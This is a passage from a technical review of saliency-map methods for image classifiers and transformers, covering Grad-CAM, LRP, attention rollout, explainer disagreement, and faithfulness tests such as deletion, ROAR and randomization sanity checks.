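where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, so that only evidence for the class remains. Finally, the program stretches the grid to the size of the picture. With a 7 × 7 grid and a picture 224 pixels wide, one cell has to cover 32 × 32 pixels, and the smooth edges of the familiar heat blobs come from the stretching.

The map shows roughly where the late layer found patterns that favour the class, and computing it takes one forward and one backward pass. In networks that, like ResNet-50, average each channel over the grid and then apply a single linear layer, the map's values before the ReLU add up exactly to the class's logit minus a constant. In other designs, averaging the gradients can lose information. If a channel raises the score at the top of the picture and lowers it equally at the bottom, its weight is 0 and the map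 leaves it out.

Nishankar and colleagues found that Grad-CAM heat scattered to the corners and background on EfficientViT, a transformer with a "linear" form of attention that needs less compute. They attribute this to every cell already drawing on the entire picture by the last layer, so a hot cell in the corner of the grid may hold information about a bicycle in the middle. Readers therefore can't rely on the usual assumption that a hot cell reflects the pixels at its own position. The same caution applies to a lesser degree to deep CNNs, whose late cells also draw on large areas.

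Grad-CAM++, a popular successor, replaces the average gradient with a ratio of higher derivatives whose denominator can cross zero. On MaxViT-S, another transformer, its map was undefined for 78 of 100 pictures.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit j divides the share Rⱼ that it received among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

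Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ] · Rⱼ.

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j. Programs add a small number ε to keep the denominator away from 0. The relevance that reaches the pixels forms the map, which describes how this particular network assembled the score. Computing the map takes one forward pass and one modified backward pass, but someone has to write a rule for every type of layer. The standard LRP program in Captum, a widely used software library, did not run on any of the eight networks that Nishankar and colleagues tested.

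Two networks can assemble the same score differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

The classifiers f and g return the same output for every input, and both return 1 when x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. For that input, the rule above attributes 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in f, but 2 and −1 in g. Someone comparing the two maps could wrongly conclude that the classifiers behave differently. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for both classifiers.

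LRP's results depend on how it treats the constant −1, which gets no share under the rule above. If the constant keeps its share, LRP gives 3 and −1 in both networks, the same numbers as multiplying the gradient by the input. Wang and colleagues describe ε-LRP, a common version, as equivalent to that product up to a scaling factor. A reader therefore needs to know more than the name "LRP" to interpret the numbers on a map.

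### Attention weights and rollout

The standard vision transformer represents each patch of the image as a list of numbers called a token. It adds one class token, which the last layer uses to compute the scores of all classes. Each attention layer updates every token using a weighted average of the tokens' *value vectors*, which are transformed copies of the tokens. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the class token's weights are easy to display as a heat map.

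An attention weight determines only how much of a patch's value vector is added to the output, and the effect on the score also depends on the vector. Suppose a sky patch has weight 0.8 and its vector at full weight would add 0.1 to the bicycle logit, while a wheel patch has weight 0.2 and its vector would add 2. The sky contributes 0.08 and the wheel 0.4, but the attention map shows the sky as four times as important.

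Information also bypasses attention through residual connections, which carry each token past the attention step unchanged. Sundararajan and colleagues made a similar objection about language networks, where attention is only one of several ways for an input to influence the output. In later layers the tokens have already mixed, so the token at the position of the sky may contain a lot of information about the wheel.

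*Attention rollout* tries to follow this mixing. Transformers compute several sets of attention weights in parallel, called heads. Rollout averages them into one matrix A_L for each layer L, adds the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the results across layers:

R_L = ½(A_L + I) · R_{L−1}, starting from R₀ = I.

The map is the class token's row of the final matrix. Suppose a model has a class token, a wheel token and a sky token, and uses the same attention weights in two layers. The class token gives 0.8 to the wheel and 0.2 to the sky, the wheel token gives 0.5 each to itself and the sky, and the sky token gives 1 to itself. After two layers, rollout assigns 0.5 to the wheel, 0.25 to the sky and 0.25 to the class token. The ratio of wheel to sky has fallen from 4:1 to 2:1 because, by the second layer, the wheel token already includes information from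 the sky. Over the many layers of a real transformer, the difference can nearly disappear. Nishankar and colleagues found that rollout maps of ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, were nearly flat.

Rollout estimates where the information in the class token came from. It needs only a forward pass, but it produces the same map for every class. Its formula contains no class score, and the network computes the attention matrices before its last layer turns the class token into scores. For Ribeiro and colleagues' guitar picture, the rollout maps for "acoustic guitar" and "Labrador" would be identical.

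Gradient-weighted attention methods produce a separate map for each class. They multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, and keep only the positive products. A weight therefore counts only if increasing it would raise that class's score. This requires a backward pass for each class, and it has the same weakness as other gradient methods. If an image shows two wheels and either alone is enough for a high class score, the gradients can be near 0 and both wheels can fade from the map.

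AttnLRP, by Achtibat and colleagues, extends relevance propagation to attention. It starts from one class's score, so its maps also differ between classes. Propagating relevance through attention is difficult because the output is a product of weights and value vectors, both of which depend on the image. AttnLRP gives half the relevance to each. It then passes the weights' half back through the softmax that produced them, treating the softmax as linear near its current values. Computing a map for ViT-B/16 took 57 milliseconds.

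Giving half of the relevance to the attention weights is a convention, and it can distort the amounts assigned to patches. If all patches had the same value vector, the attention weights would make no difference to the output. The softmax step would then pass back zero relevance, so half of the relevance passing through that layer would be lost. The ranking of patches might stay the same, but it would be wrong to read the numbers as shares of the score.

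### What people use on transformers and vision-language models

Many newer transformers have no class token and use other kinds of attention. Of the seven transformers that Nishankar and colleagues tested, rollout and AttnLRP's published rules applied only to ViT-B/16. This helps to explain why Grad-CAM, originally a method for CNNs, is still in use. Nishankar and colleagues recommend it as a default that takes little compute for transformers, except those with linear attention. To apply it to ViT-B/16, they had to take the patch tokens from the start of the last block, because after that block only the class token affects the score and the gradients of the patch tokens are 0.

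Studies disagree about how far findings on CNNs carry over to transformers. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that most explainers rank about the same on CNNs and transformers, whereas Nishankar and colleagues found that rankings transfer only weakly. Both studies found that Grad-CAM-family methods depend heavily on the network's design.

A vision-language model takes in a picture and a text and writes its answer piece by piece, so each piece has its own score and can have its own map. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, tried Grad-CAM, raw attention, rollout, AttnLRP and several other methods on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model of this kind. Their own method computes what image patch p adds directly to the logit of the next word:

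c_p = Σ α_p · (W_o W_v h_p) · e, summed over all layers and heads.

Here α_p is the attention weight, h_p is the patch's token, W_v and W_o are the matrices that turn the token into a value vector and then into output, and e is the vector the model uses to score the word. Multiplying the attention weight by the value vector's effect on the score corrects the mistake in the wheel-and-sky example. The model has already computed the weights and value vectors, so the map needs no further pass through the model.

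The formula leaves out indirect influence. If a word in the question takes in information from the wheel patch and the answer then draws on that word, the patch gets no credit for it. Gong and colleagues accept that slower methods may be more faithful, but cite earlier work that found indirect contributions to be minor. When the model writes out its reasoning before answering, they multiply the attention between image and reasoning by the attention between reasoning and answer, much as rollout multiplies attention across layers.

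The method needs to be fast because the maps are used during training. Training rewards the model when more of the map's total falls inside a box that marks the relevant part of the image. This may well teach the model to use the right evidence. But after this training, a map that highlights the right object is weaker evidence that the model relied on it, because the training favoured such maps.

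### When explainers disagree about the same picture

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explainers at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought that the raw numbers were not comparable between methods.

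The researchers turned these concerns into six measures and applied them to ResNet-18, a small CNN, on 1,449 photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP used regions from hand-drawn outlines of the objects as features. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Measure | What it compares | LIME and KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top regions that both lists contain | 0.95 |
| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same position | 0.85 |
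| Sign agreement | Share that both lists contain with the same sign | 0.92 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0.82 |
| Rank correlation | The two rankings as a whole | 0.90 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of regions in the same order | 0.93 |

Two gradient-based methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, produced rankings of single pixels with a correlation of 0.001, so the rankings were practically unrelated. Other pairs of gradient-based methods also disagreed strongly.

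Too few samples probably didn't cause the disagreement between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, since the researchers used 400 steps for the first and 200 noisy copies for the second, both more than usually recommended. But integrated gradients, unlike SmoothGrad, multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline. A ranking of about 50,000 pixels is also sensitive to noise that would average out over a region. LIME and KernelSHAP fit the same kind of regression to the same few regions, so their agreement is unsurprising, and they could both be wrong in the same way because both rely on images with regions removed.

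Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting such a conflict as a disagreement in substance only if the methods pass three checks. The first is that both methods explain the same score with the same features. The second is that their baselines and their treatment of missing features match, and the third is a measurement of each method's sampling error against a longer run. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad fail the second check because SmoothGrad has no baseline.

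Practitioners mostly choose between conflicting explanations by intuition or by their general view of the method. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for a prediction about a criminal defendant. The prediction was based on seven facts in a table, not on images. In 68% of responses, people said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When they had to resolve a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was on offer, and gradient times input 7% of the time. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, 32% concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tables. Choosing by intuition means choosing the more plausible explanation, and a method's reputation doesn't show that it is faithful in a particular case.

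Fourteen of the participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Of these, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the disagreements, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary heuristics or did not know what to do, therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

Later studies of image classifiers have found that explainers' results differ on medical images too. *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026), a pilot study, compared the areas that Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP highlighted in blood smears. It measured overlap as the area two maps share divided by the total area they cover. The overlap was 0.63 for Grad-CAM and LIME, 0.57 for Grad-CAM and SHAP, and 0.54 for LIME and SHAP. Grad-CAM's maps overlapped more with the annotated parasites (0.79 and 0.73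 for the two species) than with the LIME or SHAP maps.

For one detection in that study, Grad-CAM highlighted a staining artefact at the edge of the image, LIME highlighted the body of the parasite, and SHAP's scores were diffuse. A doctor would probably feel reassured after seeing only the LIME map but suspect a mistake after seeing only the Grad-CAM map. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), also on malaria, plots such conflicts as the absolute difference at each pixel between two maps rescaled from 0 to 1. On ResNet-18, its integrated gradients and SHAP maps scattered high scores across the whole image instead of concentrating them on the infected region.

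When one explanation method produces a poor map for a picture, another may still produce a good one. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) scored how precisely each method's map picked out the right part of a mosaic of pictures. When the classes were easy to tell apart, the scores of different methods were mostly unrelated from picture to picture.

Maps can also differ because the classifiers differ. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) applied the same explainer to different networks that predict how authentic an image looks to people. Grad-CAM maps from networks of different designs correlated only moderately, and much less than maps from networks of the same design. These differences are not necessarily errors, since two networks can reach similar answers from different evidence.

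*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training classifiers so that different explanation methods give more similar results for them. Users would then not have to choose between conflicting maps, but two methods can produce similar maps that both misrepresent how the classifier reached its decision.

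## Checking a map by removing the pixels it marks

When two explainers give different maps of the same photograph, we can test each map by removing the pixels it ranks highest, running the classifier again and measuring how far the score falls. If the score barely changes, the classifier did not need those pixels, even if they look relevant.

*RISE* (2018), which introduced the explainer of the same name, turned this idea into two widely used tests. Most researchers had been comparing maps with boxes that people drew around the objects. *RISE* argues that this comparison cannot show whether the marked pixels caused the classifier's decision.

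### Deletion and insertion

*Deletion* removes pixels from the picture, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the probability of the class after each step. *Insertion* starts from an empty picture, often black or blurred, and adds the pixels in the same order. The score for each test is the area under the curve of these probabilities. A faithful map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

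Suppose a photograph of a bicycle has four regions, and the classifier gives "bicycle" a probability of 0.9. Map A ranks the frame first, then the wheel, the saddle and the sky. Map B ranks them in the reverse order.

| Regions removed or added | Deletion, map A | Deletion, map B | Insertion, map A | Insertion, map B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
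| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Area under the curve | 0.30 | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.30 |

We get the area by averaging the probabilities before and after each step, then averaging the results over the four steps. Map A does better on both tests. Removing the frame alone more than halves the probability, while map B starts with the sky, which makes no difference.

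Both tests use only the order of the regions, so Map A would get the same scores whether the frame had nearly all the credit or all four regions had almost equal credit.

The results also depend on when the test stops. Most studies remove every pixel, but *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that some stop after removing 3.6%, 30% or 50% of them. Deletion scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if the settings match.

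Deletion and insertion can favour different explainers. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), RISE had the best insertion score on ImageNet, 0.50, while LRP scored 0.28. On deletion, where lower is better, LRP tied for first with 0.014 and RISE scored 0.044.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) attributes such differences to the image each test starts from. Deletion starts from the photograph, and a sharp map that picks out the few most important spots does well. Insertion starts from an empty picture, and a more spread-out map does better because it adds secondary evidence sooner. Both this paper and *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) prefer deletion because its early steps stay close to the photograph. That argument is reasonable, but both papers also introduce explainers that do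 worse than RISE on insertion.

Neither score means much without a random ranking for comparison. *Look at the Variance!* includes one, for 2,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. Occlusion's insertion score was worse than the random ranking's on three of the four networks. On one of them, occlusion scored 0.154 and the random ranking scored 0.233.

Some correct maps also score poorly when pixels are removed step by step. In *The Directed Prediction Change*, Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on skin photographs and on credit records. The gradient of a linear score gives the exact slope for every feature, yet it did only slightly better than random numbers when the researchers replaced features with their average values in ranked order.

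In the investment example, investment two had the steeper slope, but investment one held far more money. Removing investment one first lowers the final capital from $115,000 to $10,000, while removing investment two first lowers it only to $105,000. A ranking by slope puts investment two first, so it gets the worse deletion score even though both slopes are correct.

Iselborn and colleagues therefore propose accounting for direction by multiplying each change in the score by the sign of the feature's attribution and the sign of the change in the feature. With this correction, the gradient did much better than the other explainers on the linear models. On a deep network for skin photographs, the explainers' results overlapped much more, perhaps because each step changed many pixels at once, raising some and lowering others.

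### Measures for a chosen set and for the numbers

Deletion follows a whole ranking, but a user often looks only at the few regions that a map highlights. Let R be that set of regions, s(x) the score on the picture, s(x without R) the score with those regions removed and s(only R) the score with everything else removed. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give these definitions, which come from work on language models:

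Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R)

The classifier's score should drop a lot when the set is removed, so high comprehensiveness is good. The term "sufficiency" is confusing because a low value is better, meaning that the set alone is nearly sufficient to preserve the score. If R holds the two top regions of map A, comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1.

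A set can have the best possible value on one measure and the worst on the other. Suppose R is the front wheel. For the toy classifier that needs only one wheel, sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, the best value, but comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst, because the rear wheel keeps the score at 1 after R is removed. For the classifier that needs both wheels, both measures equal 1, which is the best value for comprehensiveness and the worst for sufficiency.

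*Infidelity* checks the map's numbers. It measures how well they predict the effect of changing the picture:

Infidelity = E[(φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²].

Here I is the change subtracted from the picture, and φ is the map. The product φ · I is the fall in score that the map predicts, and the square brackets hold the actual fall. E is the average over the changes the user chooses to test, and lower infidelity is better. If each region counts as 1 when visible and 0 when hidden, the predicted fall is the sum of the hidden regions' attributions. Suppose a map gives the frame an attribution of 0.4, and hiding the frame lowers the probability by 0.5. The squared error for that change is then 0.01.

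With real pictures, a program estimates this average from a random sample of changes. Iselborn and colleagues found that the margins of error for different explainers overlapped heavily unless the sample was large. They used 640 changes per picture. One evaluation then took a median of 95 minutes on a fast processor, compared with about 10 minutes for their own measure.

Some settings of LIME shrank nearly every coefficient to zero, and the resulting blank maps ranked last on the infidelity metric. Iselborn and colleagues disagree with that ranking. They argue that a wrong but convincing map is worse, since any user can see that a blank one is useless. Their point about what harms users is sensible, but how accurately a map describes the classifier is a separate question.

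### Pictures unlike the training data

All of these measures treat a fall in the score as a sign of lost evidence. But Jain and colleagues found that black patches can push ResNet-50 towards "crossword puzzle" whatever the patches cover. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) argues more generally that the output may change because the classifier was not trained on such images.

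One response is to let a classifier see them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a map for every picture in the dataset.
2. In each picture, replace the highest-ranked pixels, say the top 10%, with a constant value.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered pictures and measure its accuracy.
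4. Repeat this for larger shares of the pixels and for a random ranking.

The new classifier has been trained on images with missing pixels, so the gaps alone should no longer cause errors. If its accuracy falls sharply, the missing pixels held information that the remaining ones could not replace. Training varies from run to run, so Hooker and colleagues trained five classifiers for each combination of explainer and share of pixels removed.

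Several explainers scored close to a random ranking, and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) cites this result as a reason not to judge maps by eye. Later work on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, had similar results. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation*, removing pixels selected by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation left accuracy largely intact until 70% of the pixels were gone. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that integrated gradients did poorly despite satisfying completeness, while Grad-CAM was among the best.

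The shape of the maps may partly explain integrated gradients' poor results. Integrated gradients often marks scattered pixels, whose neighbours tend to have similar colours, so a new classifier can still recognise the object after the marked pixels are removed. Grad-CAM marks a solid blob, and removing it can take out the whole object. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* tested this by smoothing the maps of its own explainer, which had scored slightly below Grad-CAM. The smoothed maps did about as well as Grad-CAM's.

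Smoothing a map cannot add information about the classifier, so the better score did not come from greater faithfulness. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that such scores are persistently biased towards blurry maps.

A more basic objection is that ROAR tests a different classifier from the one that made the decision. Suppose the original classifier relies only on front wheels, and its maps correctly mark the front wheel in every photograph. ROAR removes the front wheels, and the new classifier learns to recognise bicycles by their rear wheels. Accuracy stays high, so the maps look worthless even though they were right about the original classifier. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when features are fully redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR reveals more about which features matter in the dataset than about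 a particular classifier.

The new classifier may also learn from the holes. If a map traces the outline of the bicycle, removing the marked pixels leaves a bicycle-shaped gap that reveals the class. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* points out that the positions of the missing pixels are extra cues. A precise map could therefore get a worse score than a vague one.

ROAR also requires a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution* tested eight explainers at five shares of pixels with three runs each, which makes 120 training runs, and did not repeat this on ImageNet because it would have required too much computation. Even with unlimited computing power, ROAR would produce one accuracy figure for an explainer over a whole dataset, which the owner of one photograph could not use to check whether the map of that photograph is faithful.

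ROAD, a later test, keeps the original classifier without retraining it. It fills each gap with values computed from the surrounding pixels to make the hole harder to notice. The fill still affects the result, though, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* finds the bias towards blurry maps in ROAD as well.

### Four ways to remove part of a breast scan

Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the replacement matters. They used 1,022 MRI samples, each showing one breast and labeled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant", and set aside 116 for testing. They applied seven explainers to a vision transformer classifier that processes a scan slice by slice.

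The deletion test removed patches in steps of 5%, using four methods. Three methods filled the patches with either a black value darker than anything in the test scans, an equally extreme white, or the darkest value in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, needs no fill because it prevents the transformer from using the patch at all. Lower scores in the table are better. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients over positions.

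| Ranking | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM scored 0.347, barely better than the random ranking's 0.355, and the margins of error overlap. HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking and the same maps, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random ranking 0.512, a large and clear difference.

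Under black masking, every ranking scored between 0.346 and 0.358. With three classes, a classifier with no information about a scan gives each class an average probability of one third. The first few black patches probably ruined the prediction wherever they fell, so the choice of patches made little difference.

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of explainers depends strongly on what replaces the removed pixels, but Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout took the top two places every time, and the gaps between them are well within the margins of error. The replacement has a larger effect on whether the test can distinguish any of the maps from random numbers. A hospital that tested with only black patches could therefore have rejected a useful map.

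The researchers also found that class-specific maps have an advantage in such tests. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion score under attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475. Plain attention rollout, which is not class-specific, scored 0.413, so Grad-CAM's lead over it seems to depend on using a separate map for each class.

How the maps looked was a poor guide to these scores. In a malignant case shown in the study, all the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion. Grad-CAM's map was the most diffuse, although Grad-CAM scored among the best overall.

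The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans. Poolpol and colleagues reply that a faithful map should describe what the classifier does whether or not it is right. That is true, but when a classifier's confidence is already low, it has less room to fall, so the test may separate maps less clearly than it would with a better classifier. They also acknowledge that their ranking of the explainers may not hold for stronger classifiers.

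### Thirteen explainers on eight networks

A larger comparison had even more trouble separating explainers by faithfulness. Nishankar and colleagues ran their 13 explainers and eight networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured *faithfulness correlation*:

Faithfulness correlation = Corr(s(x) − s(x without S), sum of the attributions in S).

The program removes many random sets S of the same size and checks whether sets with larger attributions cause larger falls in the score. The result is 1 for a perfect relationship and 0 for none. The average for every combination of explainer and network lay between −0.072 and 0.085. A statistical test on the 11 explainers that worked on every network showed no sign that any was consistently better (p = 0.57).

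The settings can explain much of this. For each photograph, the program removed 20 random sets of 224 features, each less than half a percent of the picture. If the attributions and the drops in score were unrelated, correlations computed from 20 pairs would have a standard deviation of about 0.23. The actual standard deviations across photographs were 0.22 to 0.25. At these settings, a faithfulness correlation for one photograph is therefore mostly noise.

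Averages over 1,000 photographs are much steadier, so some of the differences on individual networks may be real, but they do not persist from one network to another. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to these settings, which are mostly the defaults of a popular software library, though they reduced the number of sets from 100 to 20.

The way they prepared the maps may also have lowered the correlations. Before testing, they removed the minus signs from all attributions and rescaled them from 0 to 1. A region that counts strongly against "bicycle" then looks like strong evidence for it, and hiding that region raises the score when the map implies it should fall. This would lower the correlations for explainers with signed maps, such as integrated gradients, but not for Grad-CAM, which has no negative values.

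A second measure, the *faithfulness estimate*, compares attributions with changes in the model's score as features are removed step by step. It separated the explainers somewhat better, but an explainer that passes this test on a CNN can fail it on a transformer. Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on ResNet-50, a CNN, and −0.093 on MaxViT-S, a transformer. SmoothGrad fell from 0.107 to −0.328 between the same two models.

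The benchmark's main evidence that rankings of explainers do not carry over from CNNs to transformers concerns localisation rather than faithfulness. Nishankar and colleagues checked whether each map's highest pixel fell inside a box around the object. Grad-CAM's did so on 98% of photographs with ResNet-50 but only 55% with EfficientViT-B2, where a random pixel would have fallen inside the box on about 61%. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.35 across all pairs of networks and 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

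Even a reliable ranking of explainers would leave a question about the individual photograph. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* borrows a check from psychological testing, where researchers compare the verdicts of several raters. Each photograph plays the part of a rater and ranks the explainers by how well they did on it. The agreement is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance),

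so 1 means that every photograph gives the same ranking and 0 means that the rankings are random. If α is low, the explainer that wins on average may still have produced the worse map of the photograph in question.

### How two measures reverse a ranking

Noise and artificial fills could account for many of the conflicts between measures described so far. But the ranking can also reverse for the two-wheel classifier, which has neither problem because we know its score for every combination of wheels.

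For the photograph with both wheels visible, hiding one wheel at a time gives the map (0, 0), and Shapley values give (0.5, 0.5). We first calculate the infidelity of each map by testing only the removal of single wheels.

Removing either wheel leaves the score at 1. The map (0, 0) correctly predicts no fall each time, so its infidelity is 0. The map (0.5, 0.5) predicts a fall of 0.5 each time, so its infidelity is 0.5² = 0.25.

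Now suppose the test also includes removing both wheels together, and all three removals count equally. The score falls from 1 to 0 when both wheels go. The map (0, 0) predicts no fall, so its infidelity becomes (0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.333. The map (0.5, 0.5) predicts the fall exactly, so its infidelity becomes (0.25 + 0.25 + 0)/3 = 0.167. Adding one removal has reversed the ranking of the two maps, although the classifier, the photograph and the formula are the same.

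The ranking of the two maps reverses once more than a fifth of the tests remove both wheels. With three equally weighted tests, a map that gives each wheel a third has an infidelity of 0.111, lower than either of those maps. No map reaches 0, because adding one fixed value per wheel cannot describe a wheel that matters only when the other is missing.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse the others' rankings of maps. Their example has four features and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three maps. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the chosen set is each map's two highest-ranked features.

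| Map | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each map does better on one measure. The map (12, 3, 2, 1) exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but features 1 and 2 without the others give a score of only 1. Feature 1 adds a lot to the score when all the others are present and very little when only feature 2 is. Adding a feature never lowers this classifier's score, so the measures can conflict even when the classifier does nothing strange.

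### Choosing a measure

Shanklin and colleagues argue that most conflicts between measures of faithfulness arise because the measures are based on different interpretations of what an explanation means. They rewrite eight common measures in one form and find that all of them compare an explanation with the classifier's scores. In their view, most conflicts are not due to disagreement over whether a map must match the calculation inside the network or only its outputs, or to different errors in measuring the same thing.

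A map can be interpreted in several ways. A highlighted wheel can mean that the score depends on the wheel, which comprehensiveness tests, or that the wheel alone is enough to produce the score, which sufficiency tests. It can also be a prediction of how far the score will fall if the wheel is removed. Shanklin and colleagues therefore regard faithfulness as an incomplete requirement. Completing it requires specifying which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the classifier would support the explanation, and how to combine the results into one number.

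One proposal is to justify these choices by how the explanation will be used. The reasons can be *explanatory* (what the explanation is supposed to explain), *institutional* (the rules it must follow), or *normative* (the purpose it serves).

Their main example is the notice of principal reasons that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons by Shapley values, with an approved applicant as the baseline. All three kinds of reasons support a baseline close to the pass mark: the notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, an official example uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the notice should help people see where they fell short.

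When factors interact, ranking them by Shapley value can give different reasons than ranking them by how much correcting each one would lower the score. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the risk score by 4, but only together. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally between the two interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons names the late payments and the inquiries. But an applicant who fixed just one of the two interacting factors would remove all 4 points, whereas fixing the late payments would remove only 3 and fixing the inquiries 2.5. If the lender's record of credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

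Ranking factors by their individual effects would fix this case but fail when either of two factors is enough on its own for a penalty, as in the two-wheel example. Shanklin and colleagues do not offer a rule that works in both cases.

The approach does settle some questions about the bicycle. Removing the rear wheel alone tests whether a bag hanging over it would have changed the classifier's answer, and (0, 0) is the more faithful map for that question. To find out whether the classifier uses wheels at all, the tests must include removing both.

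Shanklin and colleagues' scheme is less helpful with the breast scans. The researchers wanted to know what happens when the classifier loses a patch, and black squares seem to be a poor way to find that out rather than the right way to answer a different question. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of fill changes the claim or only adds error. Their scheme also does not cover ROAR, which changes the classifier by retraining it.

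A company might also run several measures and then find a purpose that fits the one its explanations pass. Shanklin and colleagues recommend publishing the chosen measure and the reasons for choosing it. I think the disclosure would be much more convincing if the company had to make it before seeing the scores.

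## Checking a map against a known answer

Tests that remove pixels have no correct map to compare with, so their results depend heavily on what replaces the pixels and how the effect is measured. Experimenters can avoid some of this dependence by using a case where they know something about the correct map. The simplest case is a classifier that has learned nothing. If an explainer gives it the same map as a trained classifier, the map cannot depend on what the trained classifier learned.

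### Random weights and shuffled labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this idea into two tests. The first replaces the learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layer that produces the scores and working down towards the pixels. The researchers did this to Inception-v3 in 17 stages, making new maps at each one. The second test trains a new network on the same pictures with their labels shuffled, so the network can only memorise the labels. On handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, the new networks matched over 95% of the shuffled training labels but did no better than chance on new pictures.

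The researchers used four measures to compare maps before and after. Two were rank correlations between the pixels, one with the signs of the attributions and one without. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches of two maps by their averages, variances and covariance. The fourth correlates the directions of the edges in the two maps.

Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights did, so these methods passed. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Their maps stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomized. For a photograph of a junco, a small bird, Guided Backpropagation still outlined the bird when every weight in the network was random.

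For integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input, the signed rank correlation with the original maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the maps still resembled the originals when the signs were ignored. With a black baseline, both methods give a black pixel 0 whatever its gradient, and they tend to give a bright pixel a large positive or negative number even if its gradient is random, so random weights scramble the signs but leave the shape of the bird.

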